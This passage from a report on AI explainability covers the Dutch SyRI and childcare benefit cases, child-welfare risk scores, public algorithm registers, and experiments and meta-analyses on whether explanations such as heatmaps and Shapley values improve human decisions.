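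In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report when nobody could verify how the model had produced it. The government had not disclosed the model or notified the people it flagged. SHAP would not have helped them if the government had also kept the Shapley values secret.

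Besides the secrecy, the court objected to the amount of data the law allowed SyRI to use and to the lack of an independent review before each project. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk of bias against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but without access to the model, it could not tell whether the safeguards were good enough.

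The court did not order the government to publish its risk models, and it left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for keeping a model secret.

### The childcare benefits scandal

A second Dutch case had different causes. For more than a decade, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare allowances, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

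From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the applications were not told why the model had given a high score. An explanation could have shown them that nationality had affected the score, but they might not have objected, because the tax administration also used nationality in other fraud investigations.

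But the size of the debts came from an all-or-nothing interpretation of the law, not from the model. For example, a parent who had received €9,000 but could not prove they had paid the last €300 of their own share of the costs might have to repay the whole €9,000. Explaining the risk score would not have reduced that debt. Some cases also began without the model. In 2014, a fraud team that suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped the allowances of about 300 families without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong.

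These parents lacked individual reasons and a working appeal. Many could not find out which document was missing or why the tax administration had rejected the ones they sent. Some later received case files with large parts blacked out. Appeals often failed because the highest administrative court for these cases accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised lawmakers and judges as well as the tax administration. A clear letter would have helped a parent who only had to find a receipt, but not one who already knew which €300 was in dispute, because the court accepted full repayment.

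### How child-welfare staff use risk scores

Officials who use a model's output must be able to give reasons of their own. Some of the most detailed evidence on how they do this comes from US child-welfare agencies, where staff decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool uses administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter foster care. Supervisors who want to dismiss a report scored 18 or higher must go through an override procedure.

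Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors there and observed 11 of them at work. Most knew very little about how the tool worked or which data it used, even after years of using it. The county had published documents about the tool but told its staff little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff learned what they could by guessing scores in advance and discussing surprising ones with colleagues. Some calculated a score with and without a particular family member to see what changed.

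Screeners also compared scores with facts that the tool did not have. In one case, the score seemed to be high because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Repeated reports can also raise a score, but screeners sometimes concluded that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. One screener wanted to remove items and see how the score changed. These observations may explain an earlier result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) analysed past decisions and found that staff were often able to override erroneous scores.

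Part of the difficulty was that staff were judging whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted a longer-term outcome. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), which draws on the same research, reports that staff were unsure how to combine the two. Explaining how the tool calculated its scores, for example with a list of Shapley values, would not resolve this, but the county could give staff a rule for what to do when a high-scoring child seems safe today.

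*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 19 screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar tool. Along with a score, the screeners wanted to see why the model had produced it, how much each factor mattered and what could change to reduce a child's risk. The last request was a problem because the model had learned correlations, not causes.

The researchers designed five displays. They dropped one that showed similar past cases because the screeners' profession discourages deciding a case by its resemblance to others, which can introduce bias. Operators at the German power plant had found past cases very helpful, but a pump cannot suffer an injustice by being compared with another pump. Thirteen screeners then tried the other four displays on real case descriptions paired with artificial data, and reported which ones had helped:

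| Display | Share of 73 case analyses in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Factors in this case, with their SHAP values | 91.8% |
| Past cases with the same score, in summary | 20.5% |
| Tool for changing factors and seeing the new score | 16.4% |
| Importance of each factor to the model overall | 0% |

The screeners had asked for answers to "what if" questions, but they seldom found the tool helpful when it provided them. They had only five to ten minutes for a normal case and suggested that the tool would be more useful for reviewing decisions afterwards. The model was a weighted sum, which is readable in principle, but it had 461 inputs. After participants complained about the number of factors, the researchers changed the display to show ten at first.

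These ratings do not show that the SHAP display led to better decisions. When Zytek and colleagues asked participants why they trusted the model, the most common answer was that its score agreed with their own judgement. An explanation that screeners welcome most when they already agree with the model may do little to correct mistakes.

Scores may also have little influence on decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after it introduced its tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, some of which the county had randomly assigned to teams that could see a score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the tool relied too much on a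 family's history and lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. This limited influence is not necessarily a failure, since even a child with the top score of 20 had only a 35% chance of being removed from home within two years.

Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, found that child-welfare staff did not recognise two assessments they used regularly as algorithmic. Officials who do not know that an assessment uses an algorithm cannot tell families about it. In 14 of 20 interviews, staff distrusted results that left out important context. One assessment considered only the previous 30 days, so it could miss that a child in their care became severely ill every year around the holidays.

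People need a way to appeal even when a knowledgeable official makes the decision. In an experiment by Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022), explanations combined with experience helped decision-makers detect wrong suggestions from algorithms, but even experienced participants missed some. The child-welfare studies asked staff what they needed but did not ask the parents under investigation. Parents would probably care more about what the caller had alleged than about the score.

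### Access to the algorithm or an explanation of the decision

A public body can let outsiders inspect its algorithm, or it can explain a decision to the person concerned. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the two in survey experiments with two invented cases. One was a visa refusal, where officials have little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation increased people's trust in the decision, while access to the algorithm mattered less.

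FORRT's database of replication studies lists one attempt to replicate *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, carried out in China in 2025. Explanation again increased trust, but this time access did too, so FORRT classes the outcome as mixed. The value people place on access may therefore depend on the country or on how the researchers describe it.

Trust in an explanation is a poor measure of whether a public body has met its duty to give reasons, because a convincing but wrong explanation could persuade the woman in the benefit example not to appeal. Access to a model's documentation can also protect people who have no interest in reading it. Most parents in the childcare scandal would not have read the risk model's documentation, but a journalist or lawyer who did could have discovered that the model used nationality.

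### What public registers disclose

Several governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use. The Dutch government's *Algorithm Register* had 675 entries in January 2025 and 1,000 that September, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). By May 2026, it listed 1,424. A typical entry describes what an algorithm does, whether it is in use and which impact assessments the organisation has done. In one entry, the health inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it decide which new healthcare providers to check first.

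The British equivalent is a collection of records that follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The minister Murray told parliament that it covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public (*Government Departments*, 2026). The records describe a tool's purpose, data and performance, along with any fairness assessment and steps to reduce risks (Digital Government Hub, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*). The collection held 59 records in May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) and 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

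The Dutch register is about ten times as large but not necessarily more complete, because it also includes municipalities. The British requirement applies only to central government departments and some of their associated bodies, and participation is voluntary for other British organisations.

Readers can't judge how complete an algorithm register is without knowing how many algorithms are missing, and governments seldom publish that figure. One exception is the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2025), which reported jointly with the asylum ministry. By July 2025, the two ministries had registered three high-risk AI systems and 11 other algorithms with a significant impact. They still had to add seven high-risk systems and 11 other algorithms, so they had registered 14 of 32, or 44%. The Dutch Ministry of Finance, which oversees the tax administration, had registered 98 algorithms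 by May 2025.

Dutch ministries promised to register all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. One ministry set a deadline of the end of 2026 for other impactful algorithms in a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. In September 2025, the Ministry of the Interior decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being, but asked government auditors to check whether the entries were complete and of good quality.

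The British government met its end-of-2025 target of publishing a record for every relevant tool it had identified in its departments by March of that year. The target excluded tools identified later and those used by associated public bodies, so meeting it did not make the collection complete.

The Dutch register is meant mainly for citizens, although the ministry says that public bodies, supervisors and researchers increasingly use it. Struycken, the Dutch state secretary for justice, called publication in the register an essential part of citizens' legal protection. But an entry describes a system and doesn't explain individual decisions. The woman in the benefit example could learn from it that her office used water data to select claims, but not that the model had given her 55 points or what evidence the office had against her. Her lawyer could use the entry to request those details,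 but only if somebody had told her that the office had selected her claim.

In March 2026, *Working in the open*, from Britain's Government Digital Service, reported an evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust. A more demanding test would be to give the records to people who have lost a benefit and see whether they can work out what to challenge.

### Human officials and gaming

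An official has to name the rule and the evidence behind a decision, and a public body that uses a model can do the same. A claimant can dispute these reasons and a court can check them, even if the official's private motives stay hidden. The official may have decided on a hunch and thought of the reasons afterwards, and nobody can inspect the official's brain to find out. This is a good objection to requiring a complete account of how a model works, which would demand more from software than from people, but it is not an objection to requiring reasons for a decision.

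In some ways, a model is easier to examine than a person. An auditor can run 10,000 claims through it twice, changing only the claimants' nationality, and count how many results differ. The auditor cannot repeat this test on an official, who would remember the claims from the first round. Auditing a model is also more necessary, because a biased model can affect every claim in the country, while a biased official affects only the claims they handle. But the auditor can test the model only if the public body gives them access to it.

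Gaming is a more serious objection to disclosure. If the benefits office announced that low water use added 30 points, a claimant living with a partner could leave a tap running to avoid them. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets organisations withhold information that would help people game a process. The risk depends on how easily someone can fake an input. A date of birth in an official register, for example, is hard to change. Some changes are also ones the office wants, such as a claimant correcting an outdated address.

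Secrecy has its own drawbacks. In Allegheny County, it left staff puzzled by the scores but did not stop them from experimenting with the inputs. In the SyRI case, it prevented the court from checking for bias.

A public body can limit both problems by disclosing different things to different people. It could publish the model's purpose, data sources and test results, tell claimants what evidence it used against them, and show the full model to courts and auditors in confidence. European law already allows something similar for credit agencies' trade secrets. An advice charity that collected hundreds of decision letters might still work out which warning signs the model uses. The public body could guard against that by also investigating some claims at random. Claimants cannot game a random check, and the results would show how much fraud the model was missing.

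## Do explanations improve decisions?

A public body owes claimants reasons for its decisions, even if giving reasons never makes those decisions more accurate. But the case for showing an explanation to an inspector or a control-room operator depends mostly on whether they make fewer mistakes with it. Researchers test this by giving people the same AI output with and without an explanation and counting the errors. Their results range from a large improvement at a Siemens factory to an experiment in which explanations almost doubled one kind of error.

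### Circuit boards at Siemens

The Siemens experiment is good evidence that explanations can help, because it used a working model, real products and people who knew how to inspect them. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* reports that 48 workers at a factory in Zug, Switzerland, each judged photographs of 200 circuit boards in 2021. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, for example because a component was missing. Workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and could compare each photograph with a picture of a faultless board.

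Everyone saw the same AI quality score for each board, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers explained that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but did not say how often. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking the areas the AI flagged as possibly defective.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. A worker who approved every board would be right about 86% of the boards but would score only 50% on balanced accuracy.

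| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defect detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI assessments that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI assessments that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |

Workers took about five seconds per board in both groups, so the heatmap did not slow them down.

The AI's figures imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and rejecting three good boards. Workers who saw only the AI's score wrongly overruled the AI on about 13 boards each, while workers with heatmaps did so on about three. The heatmaps also helped workers correct the AI's mistakes, but there were only five to correct, so the gain was about half a board per worker. Nearly all of the improvement came from workers overruling the AI less often when it was right.

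Siemens could have achieved much of that improvement by letting the AI decide alone. Workers with heatmaps beat the AI by only 0.7 percentage points on average, although about three quarters of them did better than it. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it did not measure how well the workers performed by themselves.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from explanation. A score of 40 means something is probably wrong on the board, while a heatmap also shows where to look. The researchers point out that the heatmap adds nothing to the AI's predictive performance, but it gives a worker with ten seconds per board very useful information. A plain red box around the suspect component might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test one.

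In a repeat of the experiment with people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had no expertise in electronics, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for factory workers. This makes it less likely that the factory workers benefited mainly from comparing the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge, because laypeople should then have gained much less.

It hardly matters to the manager of an inspection line whether the heatmap explains the AI or just shows where the defect is, but the difference is important for anyone who cites the Siemens result as a reason to add explanations elsewhere. Shapley values of 30 for temperature and 20 for vibration do not show an operator which part of the pump to look at, so the Siemens result provides little evidence about whether they would help.

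### Radiologists and the AI's mistakes

The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Seven of the X-rays had at least one lesion. The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without them, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone.

Heatmaps reduced the radiologists' false alarms but did not help them find more disease. Of the 43 X-rays without lesions, a radiologist wrongly flagged about 14 on average without heatmaps and about 10 with them. The groups with and without heatmaps both detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, while the AI detected 71.4%.

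Unlike the Siemens workers, radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong assessments than those without (50.8% compared with 57.7%). They also followed more of its correct ones (82.1% compared with 72.4%). The AI misjudged five X-rays and judged 45 correctly, so on average each radiologist with heatmaps gained about four correct answers by following the AI more often when it was right, and lost about a third of one by following it more often when it was wrong. The paper gives no significance test for the loss, which could be due to chance, but a loss would be expected if the heatmaps made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

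That tradeoff was worthwhile with an AI that was right nine times out of ten, but it would be less so if the AI made more mistakes or if the mistakes radiologists accepted were missed cancers.

One likely reason for the difference between the two experiments is that circuit boards are easier to check. A Siemens worker could compare the marked area with the same area on a faultless board and see that nothing was missing. A radiologist has no image of the same patient's lungs when healthy, and marking a faint shadow may make it look more suspicious.

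### Highlights in the wrong place

A separate method often computes the heatmap, so it can also mark the wrong area when the AI is right. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, studied this with a simulated chocolate factory. In each of two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool looked for a faulty bar in pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. Before each picture, they read whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. For half of the AI-supported pictures, the system could also draw a red box around the supposed fault. Participants had five seconds to decide.

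There was no real AI, so the researchers could control its mistakes. In 70% of the pictures, the verdict was right and so was the box, if there was one. The other 30% consisted in equal parts of faults that the AI missed, false alarms, and correct verdicts with the box around an intact bar. The second experiment used only small fractures, the hardest fault to see, and produced these error rates:

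| Situation | Share of pictures | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports a fault, box in the right place | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI reports a fault, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI misses a fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| AI correctly reports no fault | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| AI raises a false alarm | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Across all pictures, boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The first experiment, with easier faults, showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

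When the box was in the wrong place, eye tracking showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had no boxes. They looked at the real fault in 54% of these pictures instead of 75%. Many apparently saw an intact bar inside the box and concluded that the AI had made a mistake.

A bad explanation led people to reject good advice. This differs from over-reliance on the AI's output, because anyone who accepted every "faulty" verdict would have been right every time. Müller and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been saving effort rather than acting irrationally, because checking the box took a moment, while checking the verdict meant searching 80 other bars.

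The overall benefit therefore depends on how often the box is in the right place. When the AI correctly reported a fault, a correctly placed box reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. If people always reacted this way, boxes would do more harm than good if fewer than about 45% were in the right place. In the experiment, 82% were. A plant could estimate its own percentage by having an expert check the heatmaps for a few hundred known defects, which is a different test from measuring the AI's accuracy.

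The participants were not professional inspectors, and two thirds of the moulds contained a fault, far more than on most production lines. Inspectors who rarely see a fault might search less thoroughly to begin with, but they might also learn which kinds of heatmap to distrust. The participants had little chance to learn this in a single session.

### Which tasks heatmaps help with

Most other experiments with heatmaps have had less encouraging results than the one at Siemens. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared showing heatmaps with giving no explanation. Of these 47, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found a cost and 70% found no effect. The percentages total more than 100 because one study could find, for example, a benefit for some images and no effect for others.

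The task made a large difference:

| Task | Usual effect of heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Detecting that a model relies on a false cue | Benefit, although people did not always reject the faulty model |
| Learning how a model tells two similar kinds of leaf apart | Benefit |
| Predicting when a model will confuse two similar kinds of fox | No benefit |
| Recognising everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
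| Telling similar birds apart, or reading medical and sonar images | Usually no benefit, sometimes harm |
| Learning to recognise a category, with heatmaps as feedback during training | Benefit |

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, so it helps when knowing where to look solves the problem. If a model identifies horses by a watermark, a heatmap that highlights the watermark reveals the fault. But a model that confuses two kinds of fox may be looking at the animal's face whether it is right or wrong, so the heatmaps for right and wrong answers look almost the same. Someone estimating a person's age from a photograph already knows to look at the wrinkles, and a heatmap does not show how many years they add.

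Müller's review left out studies of target detection, such as searching an image for a missing component, because their designs could not separate the heatmap's benefit from the AI's. The Siemens experiment did separate them, so it fills a gap in the review. Its result agrees with decades of research on visual cues in tasks such as luggage screening, where correct highlights help people find targets and wrong ones make them miss targets elsewhere.

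Heatmaps helped people judge the AI mostly when the AI was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when the AI was right. This favours giving heatmaps to developers, who are looking for the model's faults, rather than to inspectors, who are looking for faults in the product and may follow the heatmap to the wrong place.

Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages, because a study with one small benefit counts the same as a study with large benefits throughout. At least 62% of the studies used laypeople, and only about half reported a statistical analysis of how well people performed.

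### The average effect of an explanation

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments into an average. The experiments measure different things, so researchers first convert each result into a common unit. The meta-analyses discussed here use Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average score of the group with the explanation, M₀ is the average of the comparison group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. J is a correction for small samples and is slightly below 1. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means an improvement of about five points. A negative g means that the group with the explanation did worse.

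Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag made two comparisons:

| Explained AI advice compared with | Participants | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice without an explanation | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

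The first comparison combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the explanation, so it cannot show that explanations are useful. The second isolates the effect of the explanation, which is small. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would add about one correct decision in 100. The average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people without them, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect size (g) was about 1.0 in the Siemens experiment and about 0.5 in the radiologist experiment.

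Even the average effect of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag assessed each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems were unclear randomisation, the removal of participants after the experiment had started, and missing analysis plans. In the comparison with advice given without explanations, g was 0.05 for studies at low risk, 0.11 for those with some concerns, and 0.28 for those at high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowered the average to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero.

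Only four studies were at high risk, so their average is not very reliable. In the comparison with no AI, the low-risk studies instead reported the larger effects. But weaker studies often exaggerate small effects in other fields too, so it would be optimistic to expect better studies to raise the average.

In Haag's studies, which measured whether people classified cases correctly, the type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals may still be useful to a refused loan applicant, who wants to know what to change rather than how to classify a case.

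An average effect near zero can mean that explanations do very little, or that they help in some experiments and do harm in others. Haag's results suggest the first is closer to the truth, because removing five unusual results left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10, and eliminated most of the disagreement between studies. But benefits and harms can also cancel out within a single experiment. If the five situations in the chocolate experiment had been equally common, the error rate would have been about 23% with or without boxes, hiding a large benefit and a large harm.

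### Better than the person or better than both

An organisation deciding whether to keep a person in the process needs a stricter comparison. The combination of person and AI should do better than the person alone and better than the AI alone, or else it would be more accurate to leave the decision to one of them. Researchers call this synergy. In the following invented example, the person and the AI each judge 100 cases:

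| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is stronger | 80 | 90 | 87 | +7 | −3 |
| Person is stronger | 80 | 70 | 83 | +3 | +3 |

A more accurate AI helps people more, but they also lose more accuracy when they overrule it. At Siemens, for example, workers who saw only the AI's score had a balanced accuracy seven points below the AI's. Workers who saw heatmaps were 0.7 points above it.

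Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that across 370 results, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Whether the AI explained its output did not account for the differences between studies.

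An update limited to generative AI found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers published up to October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). People gained more from working with AI in studies where it gave explanations, but the researchers report no similar link between explanations and synergy, meaning that people and AI together do better than either alone. They call these comparisons exploratory because studies with explanations may also differ from the rest in other ways.

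Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. A bank may need someone who is accountable for a refusal, and a plant needs someone to act when the AI fails completely. But if an organisation keeps inspectors to catch the AI's mistakes, it should check that they do not introduce more mistakes than they catch.

### Feedback on who was right

The experiments behind these averages may underestimate what people could do with explanations after some practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024. In a typical study, participants attended a single session, judged about 30 cases without practice and never learned which of their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 included a condition with feedback on the correct answer.

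Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without this feedback. Here g measures performance against the better of human or AI alone:

| Studies | Results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

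People who had explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimated difference is positive, but its credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model) extends well below zero. In studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference.

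Explanations and feedback might work together because feedback can show people which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors. Suppose the pump's operator sees the Shapley values for 40 alarms and later learns which alarms were false. The operator might notice that most of the false alarms came on hot days, when the Shapley values attributed them almost entirely to temperature, and start to check such alarms more carefully. Without the outcomes, the operator would have no way of knowing which kind of explanation to distrust.

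But the evidence for this is weak. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from at most ten studies, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who got feedback. The studies with feedback may also have used easier tasks or better explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, controlling for a different feature of the studies each time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes it less likely that any one of those features accounts for the effect, but a randomized experiment would be stronger evidence.

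*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, a 2025 preprint by Berger, Burton and colleagues, concluded that explanations help synergy only when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. The version published in September 2026 was more cautious. It changed "only" to "mainly" and added that establishing a cause would take experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

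Such an experiment would need four groups: explanations only, feedback only, both, and neither. It should also run long enough to show whether people improve. Only three of the ten studies with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The others reported an average over the whole session, which mixes early mistakes with any later improvement.

Useful feedback is harder to get at work than in a laboratory. A chocolate inspector can find out within seconds whether a bar is broken, but a pump operator may have to wait for a fitter to open the bearing to learn what caused an alarm. A loan officer may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues accept that late or unreliable feedback can hinder learning. A plant could partly solve the problem by training operators on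 past alarms whose causes are known.

### How explanations affect reliance

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, offers one account of why explanations can fail without feedback. In their 2026 online experiment, 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI, and some also saw which features had influenced each piece of advice. The researchers counted how often participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that the AI suggested.

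Explanations had two opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong suggestions. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more wrong suggestions. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people replaced a wrong answer with correct advice.

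The experiment varied only the explanations, not trust or the sense of responsibility, so the later steps in this account rest on correlations. Even so, it suggests a remedy that leaves the explanations unchanged. An organisation could make clear that the operator, not the software, is responsible for the decision to stop a pump. That would be fair only if the operator had the time and information to overrule the software.

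A similar sense of understanding may have played a part in the apartment-price experiments, although distraction explains those results at least as well.

### Whether the user can check the explanation

An explanation may help mainly when it lets someone check the AI's output quickly, which would help explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Müller concludes something similar about heatmaps, drawing on an earlier review by Fok and Weld. At Siemens, workers could check a marked component against a reference picture. In the chocolate experiment, a good box made checking easy, but an empty box only showed that one bar out of 81 was intact. With X-rays, the heatmap showed where to look, but the radiologist still had to decide whether the shadow was a lesion.

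The explanations for the pump differ in the same way. An operator can't verify that temperature deserves 30 points, because that figure describes a calculation, but they can check within minutes whether the outlet valve is nearly closed.

When people can't check an AI's answers, they have to decide how far to trust it in general. An explanation that makes them agree with it more often will help, as it helped the radiologists, if the AI is usually right where they would have been wrong. With a weaker model, the same explanation would lead people to accept more mistakes, so a plant should know how its model compares with its own staff before making the model more persuasive.

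Expertise has inconsistent effects on how much people gain from heatmaps. Laypeople gained almost as much as factory workers from the Siemens heatmaps, probably because the reference picture supplied the knowledge they lacked. In one study that Müller reviewed, AI experts gained no more than laypeople from heatmaps of everyday objects. In another, more experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed heatmaps, while less experienced ones did better with conventional colours.

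Expertise should matter more when the screen shows nothing that can substitute for it, as when an operator has to judge a pump's vibration reading. A recording of the same pump running normally might substitute for expertise in a new operator, as the picture of a faultless circuit board did at Siemens. Haag could not test whether expertise matters more in such cases, because too few studies reported what their participants knew about AI or how accurate the explanations were.

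## What research measures and what operations need

Experiments like the one at Siemens need participants, working time and enough cases to count errors. Most researchers instead score explanations with metrics that a computer can calculate for thousands of cases overnight. These metrics describe the explanation itself, but a plant or a bank cares more about operational measures such as downtime, missed defects, fraud losses or the time spent on each case.

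### Three common metrics

Researchers test faithfulness more often than any other property, usually with a deletion test. They reset the inputs to their baseline one at a time, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and record the model's output after each step. If the attribution has identified the inputs that matter most, the output should fall quickly.

For the pump, the Shapley values were 30 points for temperature and 20 for vibration, so the test starts with temperature:

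| Order | Both readings high | After one reset | After both resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Vibration first | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Resetting temperature cuts the risk by 40 points and resetting vibration cuts it by 30, so the attribution passes. Testers often plot the outputs and measure the area under the line, and a smaller area is better. The area is 55 when temperature is reset first and 65 when vibration is reset first.

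The test uses only the order of the inputs. An attribution that gave temperature 49 points and vibration 1 would get the same score, although it would badly understate the effect of vibration.

A pass also does not help the fitter much, because resetting a reading in the software does not show whether the bearing is worn or a valve is nearly closed.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the tester used the other hot pump, with normal vibration, as the baseline, resetting temperature would change nothing and the same attribution would fail. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that results can differ between the classes a model predicts and between versions of the test.

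Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. It can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose the pump model treats temperatures of 80 °C and above as high, and vibration is already high. A rise from 79.9 °C to 80.1 °C raises the predicted risk from 20% to 60% and temperature's Shapley value from 0 to 30. A stability test would penalise the jump in the explanation, even though the model's output also jumped. An explanation that attributed every alarm to temperature would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

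Sparsity measures how few inputs an explanation names, and explanations that name fewer inputs are easier to read. "High temperature" is sparser than "high temperature and high vibration", but an operator who sees only the shorter explanation can't tell that normal vibration would also have prevented the alarm.

### When methods disagree about one case

A developer who runs two attribution methods on the same output may get different explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

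Nearly all of them accepted that the numbers would differ, because LIME and SHAP define credit differently. But they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. The researchers turned these expectations into measures, the simplest of which is

feature agreement = (inputs that appear in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those with the same direction. In an invented example, two methods explain why a lender's model gave an applicant a high risk of default:

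| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (raises risk) | Missed payment (raises risk) |
| 2 | Missed payment (raises risk) | Debt (raises risk) |
| 3 | Income (lowers risk) | Income (raises risk) |

Feature agreement is 100%, sign agreement is 67% and rank agreement is 33%. A lender that gave the applicant only the main reason would cite debt under one method and the missed payment under the other.

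Two explanation methods can disagree even if neither has a bug. Some methods use gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in each input, while SHAP replaces the input with a baseline value. If a pump model predicted the same risk for all temperatures above 90 °C, a gradient method would assign no importance to a reading of 95 °C, because a tiny change wouldn't affect the risk, but SHAP would assign it substantial importance, because replacing it with a normal temperature would lower the risk.

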